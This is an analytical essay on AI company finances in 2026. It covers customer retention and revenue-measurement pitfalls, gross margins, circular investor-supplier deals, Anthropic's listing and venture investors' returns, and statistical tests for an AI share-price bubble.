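Ramp, which issues company cards and pays bills, can see which of its customers pay for AI. It reports in *Anthropic's breakout month* that about 4% of businesses cancel OpenAI each month, and about the same share cancel Anthropic. If that rate held for a year, each would lose about 39% of the business customers it started with. Ramp counts businesses, so a small customer that leaves counts as much as a large one. Some businesses that cancel may also come back.

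Businesses can also shift spending from one AI company to another without cancelling anything. Axios' *Anthropic subscription surge cuts into OpenAI's lead* (2026) reports that 79% of OpenAI's customers in Ramp's data also paid Anthropic. It also reports that Ramp's customers are more enthusiastic about technology than businesses in general. The resulting bias may be large, since Ramp's *Business Spending Report Spring 2026* (2026) estimates that 50.4% of US businesses paid for AI in March, while the US government's estimate was 18.9%.

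Individual models lose users much faster. Tunguz (2026), a venture investor, estimates that a model keeps between high single digits and about 40% of its customers after five months. Tunguz assumes roughly 90% for software companies, and calls that assumption aggressive. The estimate for models probably overstates how many customers developers lose, because a customer who moves to the same company's next model may count as lost.

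#### Should the count start in month three?

*Retention Is All You Need* (Rodriguez and Immerman, 2025) argues that the leading AI companies have a measurement problem rather than a retention problem. Rodriguez and Immerman work at Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in such companies, and their benchmarks come from dozens of strong performers with more than $1 million of recurring revenue. Because many people try an AI product and leave within weeks, they compare revenue in month twelve with revenue in month three instead of month zero.

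Suppose a group of new customers pays $100 at first, $60 in month three and $63 in month twelve. The usual method compares month twelve with the initial payment and gives 63% retention. Comparing it with month three instead gives 105%. The second method is better for judging whether committed customers stay, but it is a poor guide to a startup's value unless the investor also removes revenue from short-lived customers. For example, if a startup earns $10 million this month, including $6 million from customers who joined in the past three months, and 40% of that $6 million will soon disappear, its lasting revenue is $7.6 million a month.

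They also describe customers who leave and return as products improve, with ChatGPT as the clearest case. In *The Great Expansion*, also from Andreessen Horowitz, Moore (2025) claims more broadly that AI has transformed revenue retention in consumer software. Poyar's figures for cheap products suggest otherwise, though the best consumer companies could still be exceptions.

### Why run-rate revenue can mislead

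Startups often report annualised run-rate revenue, usually the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve (Willison, 2026), but companies vary the method as they like. Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* that some annualise revenue from a quarter or even a single day.

One strong month can badly distort a startup's run-rate. A startup that normally earns $2 million a month, but earns $5 million when customers rush to test a new product, can report a run-rate of $60 million. If revenue then returns to normal, the startup will earn $27 million over twelve months, including the month of the rush.

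Trial contracts cause a similar problem. Poyar describes contracts that customers can leave after three months, and says 70% to 80% of customers do. Suppose a startup signs 20 such contracts at $120,000 a year and reports $2.4 million of recurring revenue. If 15 customers leave after paying for three months, it collects $1.05 million in the first year, and only $600,000 of yearly revenue remains. Poyar also warns against counting consulting work or usage-based charges as recurring revenue.

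Usage charges are hard to account for properly because they can grow quickly or disappear. According to Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*, OpenAI adds its subscription income to a yearly projection of usage charges based on recent data. A customer with a large project this month therefore raises the projection for the whole year.

#### The same sale counted two ways

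In October 2026, shares in AI companies fell after the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue was approaching $50 billion, well below the $68 billion the press had been quoting. Wheatley (2026) explains in *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower* that the higher figure included all the revenue from sales through partners, while the lower one included only OpenAI's share.

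If a customer pays $100 for Anthropic's models through a cloud provider, Anthropic records $100 of revenue and treats the provider's cut as an expense, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026). For some such sales, OpenAI records only the amount it keeps. The choice of method depends on which company controls the relationship with the customer. It doesn't change profit, but it does change any valuation based on a multiple of revenue, so an investor who compares the two companies' headline revenue will overestimate Anthropic's lead.

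### Revenue at OpenAI, Anthropic and AI application companies

Both companies have grown far faster than the startups of earlier booms. OpenAI told investors that its run-rate rose 77% in the third quarter of 2026, and 107% for business customers. Growth then stalled, and Forlini reports that the run-rate was still about $50 billion at the end of November, around 20% below the company's target. Landymore attributes this to existing customers not spending more, which is what net retention measures. OpenAI lost $13.5 billion from operations in the previous quarter, which on these figures must have exceeded its revenue.

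Anthropic's quarterly results are public because it listed on the stock market in November. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a profile by a firm that researches private companies, takes most of these figures from Anthropic's filing.

| 2026 | Revenue | Growth on previous quarter |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter | $4.7 billion | |
| Second quarter | $11.6 billion | 144% |
| Third quarter | $17.0 billion | 47% |

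Sacra estimates that Anthropic's revenue run-rate was $80 billion at the end of October, more than twice the roughly $35 billion it earned in the twelve months to September. Customers had contracted for only $13.8 billion in revenue that Anthropic had not yet earned. Usage charges provide 79% of its revenue, and customers who pay this way can spend less without breaking a contract.

Anthropic's net retention was about 900%, meaning that customers from a year earlier now pay about nine times as much in total. Net retention does not show how many customers left. Suppose ten customers each pay $10, then four leave, five stay at $10 and the last increases its spending to $850. Net retention is 900%, but gross retention is only 60%. Anthropic's revenue is less concentrated than in this example, though its five largest customers still provided about a quarter of it in the first nine months of the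 year.

Many smaller companies that build applications on these models have also grown fast. Poyar notes that some AI companies have gone from nothing to $100 million of recurring revenue in a year, and Moore describes consumer companies passing that level in under two years. These figures are mostly run-rates and come from the companies that did best.

### What remains after paying for computing

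Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing a service. Companies that sell AI products have to pay for computing every time a customer uses them. Poyar puts margins at ordinary software companies above 80%. For its *2026 State of AI Report* (2026), ICONIQ surveyed more than 300 executives at software companies that build AI products. The report gives an average margin of 45% for those products in 2025 and projects 53% for 2026 and 59% for 2027. ICONIQ is an investment firm that has backed some of the surveyed companies and co-led funding rounds for Anthropic.

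Most venture funds are more likely to own applications than a model developer, and applications earn lower margins. Upstarts Media's *Exclusive Data* (2026) reports an earlier ICONIQ survey of about 300 executives, in which application margins were 33% in 2024 and 38% in 2025, with 45% projected for 2026.

Low margins and poor retention compound each other. The next table estimates total gross profit from customers who pay $100 in their first year as $100 × margin / (1 − gross retention), assuming constant gross retention and no upgrades. The estimates use ICONIQ's 45% margin for all AI products because the survey summary does not split margins by price.

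| | Gross margin | Gross retention | Gross profit over the customers' life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary business software | 80% | 70% | $267 |
| AI product above $250 a month | 45% | 70% | $150 |
| AI product under $50 a month | 45% | 23% | $58 |

A startup that spends $100 on advertising to win such customers makes money on the first two products and loses money on the third, however fast it grows.

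Computing costs per task are falling, which should help. Two thirds of ICONIQ's respondents reported better economics per query. Retterath (2026), in *Why LPs Pass, Where to Make Money in AI*, cites Harvey, which makes AI software for lawyers and cut one of its unit costs by 55% by adapting freely available models. But customers may also use more computing. One company in ICONIQ's report budgeted ten cents for each run of an automated task, but the cost passed $1.50 as the software retried and corrected itself.

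Cheaper models also threaten companies that sell expensive ones. Anthropic estimates that its price cuts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. When model prices fall, a venture fund that holds both application startups and model developers gains on the startups but may lose on the developers.

Anthropic's computing costs rose from 48% of revenue in the second quarter to 58% in the third. The company also went from a $974 million operating profit to a loss. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, attributes this change to expensive short-term computing. Charges of about $2 billion for matching employees' donations also contributed, and without them the company would have made an operating profit. The computing costs include training new models, so they can't be used to calculate a gross margin.

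### When investors are also suppliers or customers

If a cloud company invests $10 billion in an AI developer, and the developer spends $8 billion of it on that company's computers, the cloud company can report $8 billion of revenue before any outside customer has paid anything. The arrangement makes business sense if the developer later sells its services to others, but if it can't, the cloud company has in effect paid for its own sales.

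Such arrangements are now very large. Using Bloomberg's figures, Zitron (2026) estimates in *The Rot-Bomb Bubble* that OpenAI provided $24.1 billion of Microsoft's roughly $34 billion in AI revenue in the 2026 fiscal year. Microsoft is also a major shareholder in OpenAI. Zitron is a persistent critic of the AI industry, but there is other evidence of this overlap between investors and suppliers. Google invests in Anthropic and is one of its largest suppliers, under a contract worth at least $121 billion. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), strategic business partners hold most of its non-voting shares.

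In these cases the circular payments inflate the supplier's revenue more than the startup's. Anthropic's income appears to come largely from outside customers, and it generated $6.6 billion of cash from operations in the first nine months of 2026. The greater risk to its shareholders is the size of its computing commitments. *We must pay Google the difference* (Dina, 2026) put them at $518 billion in September, and the amended filing in November put them at $895.4 billion, although the two totals may not cover the same contracts. About $70 billion is due within a year, five times the revenue customers have promised by contract.

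Application startups may depend on investors less directly, through their customers. Many AI companies sell to other startups, which pay with venture capital. If funding becomes scarce, those customers will cut their spending, and retention will fall just when the AI companies need to raise money too. How much AI revenue comes from such customers is unclear.

#### How Web3 income differed

Web3 companies earned much of their income from trading fees, which rose and fell with token prices. Many services also attracted users by paying them in newly created tokens. Suppose a service collects $10 million in fees in a year and gives users tokens worth $30 million. Its retention looks excellent as long as the tokens keep their price. If the price falls by 90%, the same rewards are worth $3 million, users leave, and the service loses their fees.

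Most AI customers pay dollars for work they want done, and their demand doesn't depend on the price of anything they hold, which is an advantage over Web3. But AI companies subsidise their customers in another way, by selling services for less than they cost to develop and run, as OpenAI's losses suggest. Customers who stay at today's prices may leave if prices rise to cover those costs.

### Does retention predict returns?

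Retention affects how large a company becomes. In Poyar's data, companies with higher net retention tended to grow faster over the long run, and among those with low retention, three times as many were shrinking as were growing quickly. These findings link retention to revenue, but a fund's return also depends on the price it paid for its stake.

In the earlier example, two startups with net retention of 82% and 48% reach $91 million and $47 million of revenue after five years. If an investor buys into each at a valuation of $200 million, and both later sell for five times revenue, the investor gets back 2.3 times the investment from the first and 1.2 times from the second, before dilution. The second startup's lower retention reduces the return about as much as paying 1.9 times the price would, which is the premium on AI startups at Series A. But if the second startup had been valued at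 half as much, the two returns would have been about equal.

Investors look at retention before they set a price. In *Why retention is so hard for new tech products*, Andrew Chen, a venture investor at Andreessen Horowitz, puts it among the first things to ask a startup about. Ambassador, which sells customer-loyalty software, cites a McKinsey analysis of net retention and valuation multiples at more than 100 business software companies. Such an analysis can show that buyers pay more for companies with good retention, but not that those buyers earn more afterwards.

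Figma, which makes design software, is a counterexample because investors who bought its shares at their peak paid too much even though its customers were spending more. Fortune (2026) reports that Figma's net retention reached 136% at the end of 2025, the highest in ten quarters, while its revenue grew 40%. Its shares had fallen more than 80% from their post-listing peak.

Neither Poyar's data nor the McKinsey analysis tracks startups to an exit, so neither measures investors' returns. Doing so would be difficult for recent AI startups, since a16z says Series A investors often have at most twelve months of usage and retention data. A startup that raises two rounds in a year may price both before any annual contract comes up for renewal.

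The typical retention rate is also a weak guide to venture returns, because a few companies make most of the profit. Most cheap AI products could lose their customers without ruining the funds that own them, if one or two others become very large. Poyar found that the best AI companies had twice the gross retention and two and a half times the net retention of younger ones, but each group had only about 50 companies. Some of the difference also arises because weak companies fail before they grow.

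Even specialists can misjudge retention at the companies that matter most. In June 2026, PitchBook estimated Anthropic's net retention at 140%, with an upper limit of 170%. Anthropic later published figures by customer group in a filing that put it at about 900%.

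## What AI investments have paid out so far

AI startups have produced very large gains for their investors, but most of those gains are still on paper. The largest by far came from Anthropic, which listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026.

### Anthropic's listing

Anthropic sold its shares for $83 each in its IPO, above the $70 to $78 it had expected, according to Phillips (2026) in *Anthropic Just Finished Its First Day as a Public Company*. It sold 980 million shares and raised $81.3 billion. The previous IPO record was the $75 billion SpaceX raised in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). The banks running the sale then bought another 147 million shares, bringing the total to about $93.5 billion, according to *Anthropic创纪录IPO* (2026) from the Chinese news agency 财联社.

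Anthropic's shares closed at $97.17 on the first day, 17% above the offer price. US stock indexes hit seven-month lows that day (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). The shares fell to $88.91 the next day and below $83 within a week, according to Terrats (2026) in *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?*. By 4 December they were at roughly $120, about 45% above the offer price according to Forlini.

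Anthropic itself sold the 980 million shares, so the money went to the company and not to the funds that had backed it. Those funds will get cash from the listing only when they sell their own shares. Employees could sell 10% of theirs on the first day (Dina, 2026, *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*), but early investors in a large listing usually have to wait months. At SpaceX, which listed in June, up to 797.6 million shares become free to sell on 8 December. If Anthropic's venture investors have to wait as long, most of them will start selling around May 2027, at whatever the price is then.

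### Gains by investor

The gains depend heavily on when each investor bought. *Anthropic上市在即，多家风投账面回报超10倍！* (金融界, 2026), published the day before the listing, estimates that Menlo Ventures' stake was worth about 21 times its cost, assuming the listing would value Anthropic at $1.4 trillion. *Anthropic IPO leaves Menlo and Lightspeed with $25bn stakes each* (Dina, 2026) values the two stakes at the end of the first week, when Anthropic was worth about $1.6 trillion. *Here's who's getting the richest from Anthropic's $81 billion IPO* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) counts the founders, early employees, Amazon and Google among the main winners. Fortune separately reports the result for Sound Ventures, a smaller venture firm.

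| Investor | Paid | Value in late November | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Menlo Ventures | | about $25 billion | about 21 |
| Sound Ventures | $435 million | $7 billion | 16 |
| Amazon | $18 billion | $172 billion | 10 |
| Lightspeed | over $3 billion | about $25 billion | about 8 |
| Iconiq | over $6 billion | over $26 billion | about 4 |

Only Anthropic's March 2025 funding round, which valued the company at $61.5 billion, has its own published estimate of returns. Faisal (2026), in *How Three Investors Turned Early Anthropic Bets Into a 15x IPO Windfall*, summarises TechCrunch's reporting that investors in that round have made about 15 times their money. Anthropic's valuation rose about 24-fold over the same period. Most of the difference is probably due to dilution, since the company issued many new shares in later rounds. Lightspeed led the round but has made only about 8 times its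 money overall, presumably because it kept buying at higher prices.

If the share price halved from its late-November level before these early investors could sell, Menlo would still have about ten times what it invested and Iconiq about twice. Anyone who bought in the listing would be down by almost half.

### Why the typical fund gains little

金融界 puts the main venture firms' combined stakes in Anthropic at more than $100 billion. US venture funds raised about $763 billion between the start of 2021 and the middle of 2026. If those funds held all of these stakes, Anthropic alone would add about 0.13 to their pooled TVPI, or 13 cents for every dollar they raised.

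Most of the 7,402 funds that US managers raised over the same period own no Anthropic shares. Anthropic has more than 400 venture firms among its investors, according to PitchBook data that 财联社 cites, and none of them holds more than 5%. Even if each of 400 firms had spread its shares over five funds, more than 70% of the funds would have no Anthropic shares, so the median fund would gain nothing directly.

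A pooled return can therefore look good while the typical fund loses money. Suppose 100 funds each invest $100 million. Ninety return 90 cents per dollar invested, and the other ten, which own a very successful company, return $5. Together they collect $13.1 billion on $10 billion, a multiple of 1.31, but the median fund's multiple is 0.9. An investor with equal amounts in all 100 funds earns 31%, while an investor who picks one fund at random has a 90% chance of losing money.

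A stake in Anthropic also has to be large relative to the fund to make much difference to its returns. Notable Capital put about 10% of the US part of a fund of more than $1 billion into the March 2025 round. At 15 times its cost, that investment is worth 1.5 times the US part of the fund, so investors could make a profit even if everything else failed. A fund that had put in 0.5% would hold a stake worth only 7.5% of the fund.

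Notable's decision to invest in Anthropic at a $61.5 billion valuation looked odd at the time. The firm invests mainly in young companies, and this was by far the highest valuation it had accepted in 25 years. Anthropic was well behind OpenAI, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had just released a strong model. The investment turned out to be excellent, but a manager who put 10% of a fund into FTX at $32 billion would have made the same kind of decision and lost the whole stake. Sequoia's largest exposure to FTX was under 3% of a fund. A position that small limited its loss, but would also have limited the gain from Anthropic.

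Much of the profit went to investors outside venture capital. At the 20 November price, Amazon's and Google's stakes were together worth about $330 billion, more than three times as much as the main venture firms' stakes. This is consistent with funding since 2023, much of which came from corporations and other outside investors.

### Listings other than the giants

Emily Zheng of PitchBook told Garfinkle that without the largest listings, the total value of exits in 2026 is as low as in every year since the pandemic. She said the stock market remains closed to most startups and that most of this year's listings were in health care.

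Leaving out the largest winners understates venture capital's average return, because a few companies always make most of the profit. But it is a reasonable way to judge the typical fund, which doesn't own SpaceX or Anthropic and has to sell ordinary companies to pay its investors.

The few sizeable technology listings have had mixed results. By 12 November, CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, was up about 52% since listing, and the AI chip maker Cerebras was down about 45%. Outside AI, the stablecoin issuer Circle was up 116% and the design software company Figma was down 42%.

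Large listings have often fallen in their first months. Phillips tracked Facebook and the five biggest technology listings since, starting from each one's first-day close. Six months later, Facebook, Alibaba, Uber, Snowflake and Rivian were all lower, and only Arm was higher. Three of the six lost more than half their value within a year. SpaceX was 14% below its first-day close in mid-November. Six companies are too few to establish a rule, but early investors tend to become free to sell at around six months, so a venture fund can't count on getting the first-day price.

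### Acquisitions and licensing deals

A startup that can't go public can look for a buyer. Zheng says acquisitions remain possible, but many buyers pay far less than earlier investors did. Her examples are Airtable and Miro, an online whiteboard company that Bending Spoons also agreed to buy at a large discount in the third quarter. Neither is an AI startup in the usual sense, but both raised money at the last boom's prices. The funds that own today's AI application companies may one day depend on similar buyers.

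Some large technology companies have paid for an AI startup's people and technology without buying the company. The startup grants a licence, its leading researchers join the larger company, and the remaining business continues under new managers. The chatbot company Character.AI was an early example. In August 2024, Google paid $2.7 billion for a non-exclusive licence and hired Noam Shazeer, one of the startup's founders, and several senior colleagues (Siegler, 2026, *A Couple Elephants in the Character.AI Bankruptcy Room*).

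Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. Its chief executive blamed legal, regulatory and operational problems, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). Families had sued the company, saying their teenage children had harmed themselves or died by suicide after using its chatbots. Disney agreed to pay $20 million for another non-exclusive licence, less than 1% of what Google had paid. Siegler thinks Google's deal badly weakened Character.AI by removing its best people, though he notes some of its troubles began earlier. The deal also turned out poorly for Google, because Shazeer left for OpenAI in less than two years.

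The bankruptcy is little evidence of what Character.AI's investors earned. They may have received much of the $2.7 billion Google paid in 2024, in which case they later lost only whatever stake they had kept. Reports of the bankruptcy don't give the amount they received. Character.AI would now be counted as a failed AI startup, and two years earlier it would have been counted as a successful acquisition, but neither count measures the cash that funds received.

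### Funds that started in 2022 or later

Funds started from 2022 to 2025 are the most likely to hold AI startups bought at recent prices, and nearly all of their reported value is an estimate. The median IRR of 2022 funds in Carta's data was close to zero in September 2025. Valuations have recovered since then, but even among funds started in 2019 and 2020, fewer than half had paid anything out by early 2026. The typical fund started in 2023 or 2024 therefore almost certainly has a DPI of zero.

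The gap between the best funds and the median is already wide in Carta's data. It will probably widen in the reports for the end of 2026, because funds that own Anthropic shares will value them at the market price and the others will have nothing comparable to report.

A listed price is a better estimate of a stake's value than the price of an old funding round, but it can change much faster. Anthropic's shares rose by about 35% between 20 November and 4 December, which would have added nearly $9 billion to a $25 billion stake.

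An imaginary 2024 fund has called $100 million and put $4 million of it into Anthropic. That stake is now worth $60 million, and the manager values the other $96 million at 1.2 times cost, or $115 million. The fund's TVPI is 1.75 and its DPI is 0. If Anthropic's shares halve before the fund can sell and the other companies fetch only 80% of their cost, the fund will finish with a TVPI of 1.07 before further fees. Without Anthropic, its TVPI would have fallen from 1.2 to 0.8.

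### Testing AI shares for a bubble

Startups can go public or find buyers at good prices only while investors pay high prices for listed technology companies. Two statistical studies in 2026 tested whether those prices showed signs of a bubble and reached different conclusions.

Sarkar and Wells (2026), in *Is There an AI Bubble?*, studied the daily share prices of twelve large companies linked to AI. They estimated how each day's price depends on the previous day's. A coefficient of 1 means the price has no tendency to accelerate, while a coefficient above 1 means it tends to rise faster as it gets higher, which researchers call explosive growth. For example, a coefficient of 1.002 means growth of 0.2% a day, or about 65% a year.

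Earlier tests of this kind assume that the size of daily price swings stays the same, but AI shares have become much more volatile at times. In one of these tests, 11 of the 12 shares showed explosive growth from 2022 to 2026. Sarkar and Wells allowed the size of the swings to change and found explosive growth in six: Alphabet, Nvidia, TSMC, Broadcom, Micron and Palantir. They counted an episode as a bubble only if the signal lasted at least two months.

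| Company | Start of episode | End of episode |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla | June 2020 | March 2021 |
| Nvidia | November 2023 | September 2024 |
| TSMC | September 2025 | still running in early 2026 |
| Alphabet | October 2025 | still running in early 2026 |
| Micron | October 2025 | still running in early 2026 |

The dates are approximate. For Nvidia, one of the paper's charts gives January to August 2024 instead. The method allows only one episode per stock, so it could miss a later one. An episode can also end without a crash. Nvidia's shares reached a new high of $147 in November 2024, two months after their episode ended.

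The evidence for most of the six is also fairly weak. A share with no bubble would cross the test's threshold about 10% of the time, so testing twelve shares would produce about one false alarm. Only Micron's coefficient had a 95% range entirely above 1.

#### Allowing for the technology itself

A share price can also grow explosively for good reasons. If investors learn that a new technology will raise profits for many years, they may push prices up faster and faster while companies adopt it. *Technology Fundamentals and False Bubble Detection* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) simulated such a market with no bubble, and a widely used test wrongly reported one in 93% of the simulations.

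They tried to correct for this in real data. They measured how the Nasdaq Composite index had moved with productivity, IT investment and the number of new patents from 2006 to 2019, then used that relationship to predict the index from 2020 to 2025. They tested the difference between the actual index and the prediction for explosive growth and found none. On average the index was about 17% below the prediction, so technology shares had risen less than the growth in technology implied.

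The correction has a serious weakness, which the researchers acknowledge. If a bubble leads companies to buy more computers, the method treats that spending as a sound reason for high share prices. This could be a considerable problem for AI, because data centres are a large part of the boom. The method also barely detected the internet bubble, the largest technology bubble on record, so it can't offer much reassurance about AI. Its test statistic for the 1990s was 1.952, just above the 10% threshold of 1.918 but below the 5% threshold of 2.175, and the result disappeared when the researchers estimated the relationship over somewhat different years.

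Sarkar and Wells found no bubble in the Nasdaq as a whole from 2020 to 2026, and Chen and colleagues found no explosive period in the index after 2000, even without the correction. The two studies disagree about individual companies. When Chen and colleagues allowed for each company's revenue and research spending, the signals for Alphabet and Nvidia disappeared, Tesla's remained, and a new one appeared for Apple. Whether Alphabet was in a bubble therefore depends mostly on how much of its price its growth can justify, which neither test can determine.

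Wang and Chen point out that a bubble can last for years and can end through rising earnings instead of falling prices. If a share trades at 40 times earnings and its earnings double while its price stays the same, it will trade at 20 times earnings. That would not be a crash, but a venture fund that was counting on higher prices when its companies listed would earn less than it expected.

#### What a bubble signal is worth to a venture investor

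Even a correct signal would be hard for fund investors to use. Sarkar and Wells date the start of the internet bubble to April 1995 and its end to September 2000. An investor who stopped committing money when the signal appeared would have missed the 1995 and 1996 venture funds, which were among the best on record.

Both data sets also end before the autumn of 2026. In October, AI shares fell after a report that OpenAI's revenue was lower than investors had believed, and by mid-November the main US indexes were back at their April levels. These falls lower the prices startups can expect when they go public or are sold, though they don't show that the earlier prices were a bubble.

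### Will the current markups hold?

Zheng, who doubts that current funds will end up worth what their valuations imply, considers Anthropic's shares an important test. If they do well, the listing will support the high valuations of private AI companies and give fund investors cash to commit more to new funds. If they do badly, investors will ask whether all AI companies are overvalued.

The share price has supported the more hopeful view so far, and some analysts expect it to rise further. The investment bank Needham began coverage with a target of $150, 81% above the offer price. But Anthropic's success would help the typical fund only indirectly, by making it easier to sell other companies. Investors could also decide that Anthropic and a few others will earn most of the industry's profits, and so pay less for the application startups that most funds own.
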